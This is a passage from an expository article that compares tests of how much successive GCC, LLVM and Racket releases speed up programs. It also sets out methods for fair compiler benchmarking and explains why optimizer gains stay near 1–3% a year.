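If the law held, code would have become 1.5 times as fast in the ten and a half years between the releases. The average speedup was 1.13 times, or 1.2% a year, a rate that would double speed in 60 years. Kapoulkine summarized the gain as 10 to 20%, which gives a doubling time between 40 and 76 years. He proposed changing the law's doubling time from 18 years to 50 and adding that the interval "keeps growing".

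Tests on this library may understate how much LLVM improved. Kapoulkine had already profiled and tuned the code, so a compiler had fewer inefficiencies left to remove. Kapoulkine had also written some routines directly with vector instructions, and most of these gained only 2 to 8%. A program full of simple loops might have gained much more, because LLVM 11 could turn ordinary loops into vector code and LLVM 2.7 couldn't. But Kapoulkine doubted that programmers could rely on this, since LLVM 11 failed to vectorize any of four simple loops that were suitable for it.

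The figure may also overstate progress in compilers generally, because in 2010 LLVM was younger than GCC and produced slower code. In Makarov's comparison that April, the best code from LLVM 2.7 trailed GCC 4.5's by 6 to 7% on integer programs and 13 to 17% on floating-point ones. Some of LLVM's later gain may therefore have been catching up with results that programmers could already get from GCC. Wichmann saw this beginning to happen by the end of 2011, when LLVM 3.0 equalled or beat GCC 4.6.0 on four of the seven small programs. A test of the whole field would compare the best compiler of each period.

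GCC did much better in a recent test over nearly as long a span. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) compiled a computer-generated program with six versions of GCC, from GCC 5 to GCC 14, which came out nine years apart. Their generator starts with a single symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with others according to fixed rules, a method from biology for modelling plant growth. The symbols stand for loops, conditions, function calls and simple array operations, so the result is a large, branching program that can run.

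| Level | Fall in running time | Speedup | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -O0 | 7% | 1.08 | 0.8% | 86 years |
| -Og (light optimization for debugging) | 47% | 1.89 | 7.3% | 10 years |
| -O1 | 32% | 1.47 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| -O3 | 27% | 1.37 | 3.6% | 20 years |

The result at -O3 comes close to the law's 18 years. No GCC developer could have tuned the compiler for this program in advance, which is an advantage over SPEC. But it is only one program, and it repeats the same few array operations, so an improvement in how GCC compiles one of those loops would speed up the whole program. The larger gains at -Og and -O1 matter less for finished software.

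These two tests also support Lopes and Regehr's objection to the on/off test. On the three tasks that Kapoulkine timed at every optimization level, LLVM's -O2 code became 8% faster over the decade and its -O0 code 7% faster. The on/off ratio rose only from 2.89 to 2.92, so it would have missed most of the improvement. In the GCC test, optimized code sped up far more than unoptimized code, and the ratio would have captured about three quarters of the progress.

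### Fifty-two programs and two years

The broadest test so far covers one of the shortest periods of compiler development. In *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled all 52 programs of the new SPEC suite with GCC 13.3.1 and GCC 15.2.0, using the same settings, and ran them on an Intel server processor. SPEC released the suite in May 2026, after both compilers had come out, so developers could not have tuned either one to the finished benchmarks.

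The researchers also counted the instructions that each program executed and the number that the processor completed per clock cycle. At a constant clock speed,

running time = instructions ÷ (instructions per cycle × cycles per second)

A compiler can therefore make a program faster by giving the processor fewer instructions or ones it can execute more quickly. In 43 of the 52 programs, both quantities changed by less than 10%. The table shows the other nine, with each GCC 15 figure divided by the GCC 13 figure. A running time below 1 means the program got faster.

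| Program | Task | Instructions | Instructions per cycle | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stockfish | Plays chess | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| diamond | Compares genetic sequences | 1.07 | 1.87 | 0.58 |
| marian (rate version) | Translates text | 0.78 | 1.15 | 0.68 |
| femflow | Simulates fluid flow | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| marian (speed version) | Translates text | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| fotonik3d | Simulates light | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
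| cloverleaf | Simulates fluid flow | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| palm | Models the atmosphere | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| graph500 | Searches a large graph | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.26 |

The chess engine executed a fifth as many instructions when compiled with GCC 15. The processor completed them at half the previous rate, but the program finished in 42% of the previous time. Wider use of vector instructions would explain this pattern, since each one does more work and may take longer. In fotonik3d and cloverleaf, the slower rate cancelled nearly all the benefit of fewer instructions. The graph search took 26% longer, although its instruction count had not changed.

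Lin and colleagues wanted to know how much the choice of compiler affects studies of processors, so they do not calculate an average speedup, but their figures allow an estimate. If the other 43 programs ran as fast as before, the geometric mean of all 52 speedups is 1.04, or 2% a year, and the doubling time is 36 years. If those 43 programs were on average 2% faster, the doubling time falls to 25 years, and if they were 2% slower, it rises to 62. Leaving out the chess engine lengthens the doubling time about as much as that 2% slowdown. An average over so short a period depends heavily on a few programs. Most users upgrading from GCC 13 to GCC 15 would notice little change in speed.

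### New code for new compilers

A version test keeps the source code fixed, which can hide part of what compilers contribute. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (2021), a response to Kapoulkine's experiment, credits Regehr with the point that compiler work mostly goes into making new code fast, and much less into speeding up code from 20 years ago. Programmers can use convenient features freely if they trust the compiler to remove the slowdown. Old benchmarks contain few such features because they would have made the programs too slow at the time.

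The response tested Racket, a language descended from Lisp, on one program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. The version from January 2004 took 18.57 seconds. The version from February 2021 ran the same code in 1.18 seconds, which is 15.7 times as fast and means that speed doubled every 4.3 years on average. A version of the program that used newer language features took 0.26 seconds, and one that also ran on several processor cores took 0.13 seconds.

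One small program can't establish a rate for a whole language. Racket's developers had also replaced most of the implementation since 2004, which accounts for the large gain, according to the response. GCC had no comparable change to make because it was already a mature optimizing compiler in 2003. The Racket result is therefore a better guide to what happens when a slow language gets a good compiler than to further progress in C compilers. It does show that an average based on GCC and LLVM would understate the speedup some programmers got.

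### Comparing the results

The table collects the tests. Where a test used the same settings across optimization levels, it gives the result at -O2 or -O3.

| Test | Compilers | Programs | Speedup | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, using Makarov's runs | GCC 3.2 to 4.5, 2003–2010 | 12 integer, 32-bit | 1.05 | 0.6% | 120 years |
| Jones, using Makarov's runs | GCC 4.0 to 4.5, 2005–2010 | 12 integer, 64-bit | 1.07 | 1.4% | 50 years |
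| Jones, using Makarov's runs | GCC, up to 2010 | 4 floating-point, 32-bit | – | 12% | 6 years |
| Wichmann | GCC 3.4.6 to 4.6.0, 2006–2011 | 7 small | No gain on 5 of 7 | – | – |
| Makarov, near-best settings | GCC 4.2 to 4.8, 2007–2013 | 12 integer, 14 floating-point | 1.10 to 1.28 | 1.7 to 4.3% | 17 to 41 years |
| Kapoulkine | LLVM 2.7 to 11, 2010–2020 | 12 tasks in one library | 1.13 | 1.2% | 60 years |
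| da Silva and colleagues | GCC 5 to 14, 2015–2024 | 1 generated | 1.37 | 3.6% | 20 years |
| Jambor and colleagues | GCC 13 to 15, 2023–2025 | 10 integer | 1.06 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Lin and colleagues, estimated | GCC 13 to 15, 2023–2025 | 52 | 1.04 | 2.0% | 36 years |
| *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* | Racket, 2004–2021 | 1 | 15.7 | 17.5% | 4.3 years |

Much of the spread comes from the kind of program and the instructions available to the compiler. Vector instructions can greatly speed up programs that repeat simple arithmetic over large arrays, but usually not programs full of decisions and scattered memory accesses, which make up much of everyday software. The highest rates among the C compilers come either from floating-point programs or from tests of only a few programs.

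None of the tests covers both a long period and a wide range of programs. The 2026 test of 52 programs deserves the most weight as a sample of current software, but it spans only two years, which is too short to establish a trend. Makarov's test of nine releases is the best record of steady work on one compiler, though the benchmarks were old and familiar to the compiler's developers. Kapoulkine's test and the one with the generated program each cover about a decade but sample very little code, and their rates of speedup differ by a factor of three. The tests of the Racket program and the four floating-point programs in 32-bit code deserve the least weight.

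This evidence best fits a speedup of 1% to 3% a year for C and C++ programs as a whole, which would double their speed every 23 to 70 years. In 2018, before most of these tests, Lopes and Regehr judged that 4% a year "likely overstates performance gains due to compiler optimizations". The later results support that judgment, at least for mature compilers. Programs that suit new vector instructions may gain 4% a year, but that is too high for typical programs.

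In about 2000, the computer scientist William Pugh doubted that another 18 years of compiler work would double the speed of SPEC's integer programs of 2000 on a Pentium III. Fixing the processor excludes gains from instructions that chipmakers added later. Nobody seems to have run exactly that test, but Makarov's results for the same programs in 32-bit code come close. They show a speedup of 1.05 from 2003 to 2010 and, with near-best settings on a much newer processor, 1.21 from 2007 to 2013. The product of the two is only 1.27, even though it counts 2007 to 2010 twice and includes any gains from instructions that the Pentium III lacked. To reach a factor of 2 by 2018, GCC would have had to improve by about 9.5% a year in the remaining five years, much faster than in any of the broad tests. Pugh was almost certainly right about GCC. Commercial compilers could have improved more, but they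 were often ahead of GCC in 2000 and so probably had less room to improve.

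## Choosing programs, settings and statistics for a fair test

Estimates of compiler progress from the broader version tests range from 0.6% to 4.3% a year. Much of that spread comes from the testers' decisions about which programs to compile, for which processor, with which settings and libraries, how often to run them and how to average the results.

A test that spans many years can tolerate some error. Over 20 years, a gain of 1% a year produces a speedup of 1.22, 3% a year produces 1.81, and Proebsting's law predicts 2.16. A 5% error in the final speedup changes the yearly rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. Some of the choices below cause much larger errors.

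### Programs

A single program can distort an average badly. Libquantum, which simulates a quantum computer, is one of the 12 integer programs in the 2006 edition of SPEC CPU. *CPU DB*, a 2012 article about a Stanford University database of processors, reports that libquantum's scores on one Intel processor design rose by a factor of 18 with no change to the hardware. The program does much of its computing in one inner loop, and compilers got better at transforming that loop.

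Suppose a test covers ten programs over ten years. Nine of them speed up by a factor of 1.10 and the tenth by a factor of 18.

| Summary of the ten programs | Speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.79 | 7 years |
| Geometric mean | 1.45 | 18.5 years |
| Total running time, if all ten took equally long at first | 1.21 | 36 years |
| Median | 1.10 | 73 years |

The geometric mean reduces the outlier's influence but doesn't remove it. Here one loop shortens the calculated doubling time from 73 years to almost exactly Proebsting's 18. The gain is real for anyone who runs libquantum, but it is little evidence of how much other programs sped up. Recalculating the average with each program left out in turn shows whether a single program is skewing it.

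Extra processor cores may also have raised libquantum's scores. According to *CPU DB*, many SPEC scores come from runs with automatic parallelization, which lets a compiler spread a loop over several cores even when the score is meant to measure only one. A tester can detect this by comparing a program's total processor time with the elapsed time.

A compiler may remove a calculation whose result the program never uses, which can look like a huge speedup. Domke (2021), in *A64FX*, compared five compiler setups on the processor of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. One small program, which multiplies a matrix by vectors, took 0.085 seconds with the recommended compiler and ran 250,000 times as fast with another. That leaves time for about 750 processor cycles, so the second compiler had probably removed the calculation. This one ratio would multiply the geometric mean speedup of the 30 programs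 in its suite by 1.5. To prevent such removals, testers should make every program print a value that depends on the whole calculation, and check that value.

Hand-tuned code biases a test in the other direction. *Optimizing real-world applications with GCC Link Time Optimization* (Glek and Hubička, 2010) reports that GCC's then-new link-time optimization gave the Firefox browser anything from a 0.5% loss to a 1.8% gain on four speed tests. When GCC was used to compile itself this way at -O2, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. In both cases, the programmers had already done most of the optimizer's work by hand, for instance by moving short functions to places where a compiler that sees one file at a time could inline them. Kapoulkine's 3D model library has the same problem. Including untuned programs, and reporting them separately, would show how much hand-tuning affects the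 results.

Synthetic programs carry a different risk, because they may expose differences between compilers that hardly affect ordinary software. In *The Unseen Delta*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2026) used a processor simulator and manual analysis to examine 34 missed optimizations that earlier researchers had reported. They judged that six of the seven from real programs would slow a program down substantially, but only five of the 27 from synthetic programs would.

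### Target processor

GCC's -mtune and -march options are easy to confuse. The first arranges code to suit a particular processor but uses only instructions that older ones also have, while -march allows every instruction the named processor supports. Makarov's test of nine GCC releases, which Jones analysed on the blog Shape of Code, used -mtune for its 32-bit code and so may have kept GCC from using newer vector instructions.

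Liu, Wang and Wang found no discernible benefit from -mtune with recent versions of GCC and Clang, but significant gains from -march. They left -march out of their main comparison because programs compiled with it may not run on older machines, which limits the flag's use in ready-made software. Ready-made programs therefore gain less from a new compiler than programs compiled for one machine.

A tester can measure both by running the new compiler twice. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds with the old compiler, 80 with the new compiler restricted to the old instructions, and 60 with the new compiler using all of them. The total speedup is

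100/60 = 100/80 × 80/60 = 1.25 × 1.33 = 1.67

The factor of 1.25 is the compiler's alone. The factor of 1.33 needed both the compiler and the new circuits.

Testing on a processor with a new design can exaggerate compiler progress, because the first compilers for it are often poor. Fujitsu's compiler for the Fugaku processor failed to reorder the nested loops in a matrix multiplication, while Intel's compiler did reorder them. Domke found that an Intel core with less than half the theoretical peak speed finished the task 64 times as fast. If a test of successive compiler versions started with Fujitsu's compiler, fixing such omissions would look like rapid progress. A burst of large gains soon after a processor's release suggests this bias. Testers can avoid it by choosing a processor family that compiler developers had already supported for several years at the start of the test.

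### Compiler settings

Tests at -O2 or -O3 miss techniques that programmers have to turn on separately, such as link-time optimization. Glek and Hubička compared it on SPEC's 2006 programs with -O3 plus a few extra options, including one that lets GCC use all of the processor's instructions. The largest gain on an integer program was 7%, for a video encoder. One scientific program, bwaves, gained nothing because GCC wrongly classified its busiest code as rarely used. With that classification turned off, it gained 15%.

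Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Profiling to Optimization*, measured profile-guided optimization with GCC 12 and LLVM 15. They collected profiles by instrumentation, which adds counters to the program and yields exact counts, and by sampling, which checks at intervals which instruction the processor is executing. Exact counts usually helped more than sampling. The survey's text reports that exact counts gave gains of 2 to 10% on all of SPEC's 2017 integer programs, but its tables show smaller gains on many and losses on several. It also cites gains of 5 to 30% on real applications.

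Flag tuning means searching for the best combination of individual optimizations for one program. GCC 8.3 has 106 that can be turned on or off, so there are 2^106 combinations, far too many to try. In *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time*, Jones cited an earlier search that beat GCC's standard optimization levels by up to 13%. In *Compiler Auto-tuning through Multiple Phase Learning*, Zhu, Hao and Chen (2023) timed a few combinations, trained a model to predict the running times of others, and used its predictions to guide the search. They allowed 6,000 seconds per program.

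The table shows the gains over -O3 from each technique. The averages are geometric means of the published results.

| Technique | Compilers and programs | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link-time optimization | GCC, 11 SPEC integer | −1.3% to +7.0% | +1.4% |
| Link-time optimization | GCC, 16 SPEC floating-point | −2.1% to +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Profile-guided, exact counts | GCC and LLVM on Intel and Arm, 9 SPEC integer | −6.2% to +13.8% | +1.1% to +3.1% |
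| Profile-guided, sampled | GCC and LLVM on Intel, 9 SPEC integer | −17.5% to +8.6% | −2.6% to −0.5% |
| Flag tuning | GCC, 20 small programs | +1.0% to +45.1% | +10.8% |
| Flag tuning | LLVM, 20 small programs | +1.3% to +36.1% | +6.8% |

A few large gains raise the average gain from flag tuning above the median, which was 5% with GCC and 4% with LLVM. The search also times many candidates and picks the fastest, so the winner's measured gain is partly due to lucky timing. Timing the winner again in fresh runs removes that advantage.

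These figures limit how much progress an ordinary -O2 or -O3 test could have missed. Multiplying the average integer gains from link-time optimization, exact profiles and flag tuning gives a factor between 1.09 and 1.16. If all of that gain had arisen within 20 years, it would add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate. The real addition is probably smaller, because the techniques overlap and some are old. Digital's compilers already used profiles in the runs that Scott analysed. A fair test should therefore use the best settings for the old compiler too, and allow as much time to search for them as for the new compiler's. Profiles should come from different input than the timed runs use, or the compiler will be tuning for the test itself.

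The choice of compiler can matter more than any of these settings. Across 108 benchmarks on the Fugaku processor, Domke found that picking the best of five compiler setups for each program gave a median improvement of 16% over the recommended setup. Fujitsu's compiler was usually best for Fortran and GCC for integer programs, while compilers based on Clang were often best for C and C++.

The differences are smaller on mature processors but still common. Liu, Wang and Wang compiled 54 programs at -O3 with GCC 15.1 and Clang 20.1 and ran them on an Intel processor. The two versions differed in speed by more than 5% for half the programs, with Clang faster on 14 and GCC on 13. To measure progress in the field, a tester should therefore use whichever of two compilers produces the faster code for each program, at both the start and the end of the period. Doing so only at the end would overstate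 the gain.

### Libraries

Most programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions for tasks such as sorting, arithmetic and memory management. Operating systems usually supply them already compiled. A tester who recompiles only the program leaves that part of its work unchanged. If a fraction f of the original running time is spent in such libraries and the compiler speeds up the rest by a factor s, the measured speedup is

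S = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

If a program spends half its time in libraries and s = 1.5, the overall speedup is 1.2 instead of 1.5. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, can measure f. Precompiled libraries also block link-time optimization, which can't work across code available only as machine instructions.

The opposite error occurs when each compiler is tested with libraries from its own period. If a programmer rewrote a sorting function to make it faster, the speedup then counts as compiler progress. Compiling one version of the library source with every compiler avoids both errors.

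A compiler may also use parts of another. Domke had trouble with LLVM's Fortran front end and used Fujitsu's Fortran compiler instead. The LLVM results for Fortran programs are therefore close to Fujitsu's and are of little use for judging LLVM. Scott's floating-point test had a similar flaw.

### Memory layout and repetition

A program's speed depends partly on where its code and data are in memory. Addresses affect how well the processor can keep recently used memory in its small, fast caches and predict which way each branch will go. Almost any change to a compiler moves the compiled code around, so a new release can make a program faster or slower by accident.

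In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) measured how large such accidents can be. They tested whether GCC's -O3 produces faster code than -O2, using 12 C programs from SPEC's 2006 suite. In one experiment they changed only the link order, the arbitrary order in which the linker joins a program's separately compiled pieces. Across 33 link orders on an Intel Core 2 processor, the speedup of -O3 over -O2 for perlbench, a Perl interpreter, ranged from 0.92 (8% slower) to 1.10 (10% faster).

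In another experiment, they added unused text to the environment, a block of settings, such as the user's name, that the operating system places in memory before a program starts. The speedup of lbm, a fluid simulation, then varied between 0.88 and 1.09. A larger environment shifts the stack, the area of memory where functions keep temporary values. When they fixed the stack's starting address, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment elsewhere in memory.

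Most programs were less sensitive. On the Core 2, the median range was 2 percentage points for link order and 1 for environment size. On the older Pentium 4, the medians were 8 and 4. Makarov's nine-release test used a Pentium 4 and ran each program once, although SPEC requires three runs. Layout alone could therefore account for the small gains of gzip and vpr.

Running the same compiled program again doesn't solve the problem, because the layout stays the same. The five runs behind each perlbench result agreed closely. Averaging over the 12 programs didn't solve it either. When Mytkowicz and colleagues calculated the suite's average speedup in 66 setups, it varied by 7%. An error that large would change the estimated annual speedup by 3.4 percentage points in a two-year version test but only 0.3 in a 20-year one, which is a strong reason to prefer long tests.

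Their remedy was to vary the setup at random and average the results. They combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 setups. On average, -O3 sped up the program by a factor of 1.007, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.003.

Curtsinger and Berger automated this remedy in *STABILIZER* (2013). Their tool moves a program's functions, stack and other data to random places, and moves the functions again every half second while the program runs, so each run averages over many layouts. They tested LLVM 3.1 on 18 SPEC programs. Nine ran at significantly different speeds at -O3 and -O2, and three of those were slower at -O3. Across all 18, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.264), and they concluded that -O3's effect was "indistinguishable from random noise".

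That conclusion is easy to overstate, because the average difference was about 1.2 times its standard error, which is compatible with either no effect or a small real gain. In the same analysis, the average advantage of -O2 over -O1 was not significant at the usual 95% level (p = 0.09), although 17 of the 18 programs changed significantly. When a setting helps some programs and harms others, 18 programs are too few to establish a small average gain. The result does show that a table of single timings is not enough evidence for a difference of a few percent between two compilers.

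Newer processors have the same problem. *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers* (2025) reports that adding code that never runs changed programs' speed by up to 5% in either direction on recent Intel cores. The fluid simulation that slowed down with GCC 15 is a more extreme case.

Some experienced testers consider elaborate precautions unnecessary. *How to benchmark* (2026) argues that running benchmarks the way people normally run programs mostly works well enough. This is reasonable advice for detecting a twofold speedup, but risky for measuring gains of 1% to 3% over a year or two.

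The best use of a fixed number of runs follows from where the variation arises. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) recommends repeating an experiment at several levels, including compilation, and choosing the number of repetitions at each level accordingly. If layout varies the running time by a standard deviation of L and repeated runs of one build vary it by R, the standard error of the average over b builds with r runs each is

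√(L²/b + R²/(b × r))

Suppose a program's running time has a standard deviation of 3% between builds with different link orders (L) and 0.5% between runs of the same build (R). Thirty runs of one build give a standard error of 3.0%, hardly better than a single run. Ten builds with different link orders, run three times each, give 0.95% for the same 30 runs.

The choice of machine and the order of runs can also affect the results. *Measuring Tabular Data Formats Cold* (2026), a test of data file formats, cites evidence that supposedly identical machines differ enough to change conclusions. The test randomized the order of runs and spread them over several sessions, so that a slow change, such as the processor warming up, would not affect only one side of the comparison.

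Reporting only the best run can also mislead. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) argues that published speedups are hard to reproduce because they usually describe rare events. Domke used the fastest of ten runs, as did Liu, Wang and Wang. This filters out interruptions by other software, but it describes an unusually good run, so a comparison should also give the median.

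### Averages and missing results

The mean and median speedup can differ widely in the same test. On a group of scientific programs from the United States, Domke found that choosing the best compiler gave a mean speedup of 1.65 but a median of 1.09. A few programs with huge gains raised the mean well above the speedup of a typical program. Reporting only one of these figures hides how uneven the gains are.

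An average also needs a margin of error that reflects the choice of programs. To calculate one, take the logarithms of the n speedups, find their mean m and standard deviation d, and convert back:

95% interval ≈ e^(m − 2d/√n) to e^(m + 2d/√n)

For Kapoulkine's 12 tasks, m is 0.123 and d is 0.117, so the average speedup of 1.13 has an interval from 1.06 to 1.21. The doubling time could be from 38 to 130 years. Even this range is too narrow for software in general, because all the tasks come from one library.

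Leaving out programs that a compiler fails on can also bias the average. In Domke's test, GCC produced faulty versions of six of the 22 small programs taken from Fugaku's priority applications. In a test of compilers released 20 years apart, the older one will fail mostly on newer code, and leaving that code out biases the sample towards programs that suited old compilers. The test's report should therefore list every failure.

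When no machine or benchmark suite spans the whole period, a tester can compare the old compiler with an intermediate one on an old machine, compare the intermediate one with the new one on a newer machine, and multiply the speedups. *CPU DB* links different editions of SPEC in a similar way, using systems with scores in both. Each link adds error, and the method assumes that a gain on one machine would carry over to the other.

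### A protocol for a 20-year test

1. Choose four releases of a compiler, one from each end of the period and two from between. Repeat the test with a rival compiler if possible.
2. Choose at least 30 real programs before measuring anything. Include some that compiler developers have long used as benchmarks and some that they have not, and report the two groups separately. Check every program's output.
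3. Use a processor that can run code from every release. Compile once with only the instructions that all the releases support, and once with the newest instructions that each release can use.
4. Test -O2, then test each release at its best, with link-time optimization, profiles from separate input and equal time for flag tuning.
5. Compile the libraries from the same source with every release, and report how much time each program spends in code that the tester could not recompile.
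6. Make ten builds of each program with random link orders, and vary the environment size. Run each build three times, in random order, and repeat the test on a second machine.
7. Publish every program's speedup, the geometric mean with its interval, the median, and the mean without the largest gain.
8. Calculate a yearly rate for each period between releases as well as for the whole 20 years.

With three configurations per release (-O2 with old instructions, -O2 with new ones, and the best settings), this comes to 10,800 timed runs for one compiler. At a minute each, they would take seven and a half days on one machine, not counting the flag tuning. If speedups varied twice as much between programs as in Kapoulkine's ten-year test, testing 30 programs would give the yearly rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, enough to distinguish 1% a year from 3%.

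## Why the gains are small and whether they are worth having

### Early compilers

Compilers speed up programs by only 1% to 3% a year partly because the first successful one was already good. IBM released its FORTRAN compiler for the 704, a large scientific computer, in April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes an early job in which a programmer, after a one-day course, wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days and would not have made the program appreciably faster.

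Backus's team had aimed for speed from the start. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) reports that earlier systems for making programming easier had slowed programs by a factor of five or ten. Much of that slowness went unnoticed because computers without built-in floating-point arithmetic spent most of their time simulating it. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times as fast, which exposed every other inefficiency. The team feared that programmers would reject a compiler whose output ran at half the speed of hand-written code. Schneck's *A Survey of Compiler Optimization Techniques* reports that a quarter of the compiler's instructions were for optimization. That would be about 6,000 of its 25,000 instructions.

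Much of this effort went into loops over tables of numbers. Finding an element's address from its row and column takes a multiplication. Where a loop moved through a table in even steps, the compiler instead added a constant to the previous address, as a good programmer would. It also moved calculations out of loops. Backus says no other compiler handled loops and tables as well until the middle or late 1960s. Scott used these same techniques to explain why scientific programs gained so much from optimization, so some of the speedup Scott spread over 45 years was already available in 1957.

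Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported after a year of use that FORTRAN programs ran at about the speed of hand-written ones. A firm that wrote programs under contract had also found that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. The evidence on speed is thin, since it comes from the compiler's own developers and includes no timings of the same program written both ways. Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, add that the speed depended on programmers writing their loops with FORTRAN's DO statement. The IBM 704 was also a simple machine to write code for. Later processors had caches and vector instructions, which compilers could not always use as well as a careful programmer, and some compiler work since then has gone into closing that gap.

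By the end of the 1960s, IBM's products used the main optimization techniques. *Object code optimization*, a 1969 paper, describes how the company's FORTRAN H compiler found loops and removed repeated calculations across a whole program unit. The compiler did this by working out which statements must run before others, a method compilers still use.

However, FORTRAN H did not match the best hand-written code. *Unrolling Loops in FORTRAN* (1979) timed a short routine that adds a multiple of one list of numbers to another. The plain version, compiled with FORTRAN H, took 1.27 times as long as one the programmer had unrolled by hand to do four steps per pass. Unrolling to five steps was worse than four, so the programmer had to find the best number by trial.

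The computer scientist Donald Knuth had looked into the same gap in the summer of 1970, with about a dozen students and people from the software industry. *An empirical study of FORTRAN programs* (Knuth, 1971) examined programs written for ordinary use. The group scored a random sample of inner loops at five levels of optimization, and *An analysis of the loop optimization scores* (Hoaglin, 1973) later reanalysed the scores. Knuth's main conclusion was that every computer system should keep program profiles, which are counts of how often each statement runs. Bernstein, on a web page about compilers, quotes Knuth's 1974 recollection that the group had tried hard to see how a machine could compete with their best hand-optimized code, and kept finding that the compiler needed information only the programmer had.

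So by about 1970 compilers could roughly match ordinary hand-written code, at least for FORTRAN programs. After that, they could speed up a typical program only by approaching the code experts could write by hand or by using new hardware well.

### What a compiler may change

An expert can change the steps a program takes as long as the result is good enough for its purpose, but a compiler has to preserve the program's behaviour for every input the language allows. It can speed up a slow search through an unsorted list, but it won't sort the list to allow a faster search. Another part of the program may rely on the original order, and sorting saves time overall only if the program searches the list often.

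The requirement can keep a compiler from doing even simple algebra. In the loop at the start of this article, adding first and multiplying once gives the same answer for whole numbers, but not always for floating-point numbers, because the computer rounds after every step. In the usual 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes to 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes to 1. So a compiler can't freely reorder a floating-point sum, which also keeps it from adding several numbers at a time with vector instructions. Compilers have a setting that permits the reordering, but -O2 and -O3 leave it off.

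C and C++ give compilers more freedom through undefined behaviour, which covers errors whose results the language doesn't define. One example is signed overflow, when a signed integer grows too large for its storage. Since a correct program never does this, the compiler may assume that it doesn't happen and simplify a + b > a to b > 0. The assumption can also speed up loops. Many loops count with a 32-bit integer while memory addresses have 64 bits, so a literal translation converts the counter on every pass. If the counter can't overflow, the compiler can keep it in 64 bits throughout, which speeds up some small loops by as much as 40% on certain processors.

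This freedom has also caused security holes. In one case, a Linux kernel function used a pointer before checking whether it was valid. Using an invalid pointer is undefined behaviour, so the compiler assumed the pointer was valid and deleted the check.

Popescu and Lopes (2025), in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, measured how much faster programs run when the compiler exploits undefined behaviour. They identified 18 ways LLVM does this and added 12 compiler flags so that they could turn each one off. They then compiled 24 programs, totalling 7.3 million lines of code, and ran 129 performance tests on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The overall gains were minimal. On the Arm processor with link-time optimization, programs ran slightly faster on average when LLVM did not exploit undefined behaviour.

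Popescu and Lopes traced the causes of 12 of the larger performance changes. The worst was a 13% slowdown in simdjson, a program that reads structured text, and link-time optimization removed it. Only two of the losses, of 3% and 4%, seemed impossible to recover with standard compiler techniques. One program ran 7% faster with extra checks on division because they happened to move a busy loop to a better position in memory.

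The study covers one compiler, and Popescu and Lopes think they probably missed some uses of undefined behaviour. They also treated any difference below 2% as noise, even though 2% is as much as compilers typically gain in a year. But the result agrees with a smaller test that the compiler researcher Anton Ertl described in the comments on a blog post, *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*. On several versions of one program, the effect of optimizations that rely on undefined behaviour ranged from a 5% loss of speed to a 4% gain. Letting compilers assume more about C code has thus made programs only slightly faster, and it has led to bugs.

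### Hard problems and little time

A compiler also has to find the good changes among those it is allowed to make. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* points out that many of the problems in doing this, such as choosing the best possible instructions, are intractable, meaning that no known method solves them exactly in a reasonable time for large programs. Compilers use rules of thumb instead.

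The problems also affect one another. Lopes and Regehr give the example of a function that uses five operations to calculate −a and −b, then their difference and their sum, and then combine these two results. LLVM has one rule that rewrites the difference as b − a and another that rewrites the sum as −(a + b).

| Rewrites applied | Operations |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Difference only | 5 |
| Sum only | 6 |
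| Both | 4 |

A compiler that accepts only rewrites with an immediate benefit would never get from five operations to four, so LLVM's developers let it rewrite the sum even when this doesn't help immediately. But in a similar function that also stores −a and −b in memory, the rewrite increases the number of operations from three to four, because the program still needs both values.

The same difficulty arises between whole optimization passes, each of which makes one kind of change throughout the program. One pass may create opportunities for the next or destroy them, so the order matters, and the best order differs between programs. Ten passes can run in 3.6 million orders. Kapoulkine's 3D model library took 1.35 seconds to compile with LLVM 11, and at that speed, trying every order would take 57 days. Compilers have many more than ten passes, so their developers settle on a fixed order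 that works well for most programs, even though it won't be the best for many of them.

Small errors in a compiler's estimates can also slow programs down. Inlining depends on an estimate of a function's size, and the compiler doesn't inline a function slightly above the limit. In the compression program zstd, Popescu and Lopes found a function that one extra operation pushed over LLVM's limit. The operation added no work, because the processor's shift instruction already included it, but the program ran 2.1% slower. Developers can easily fix such cases once someone finds them, but finding them one at a time is slow, and each fix helps few programs.

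### Compile times

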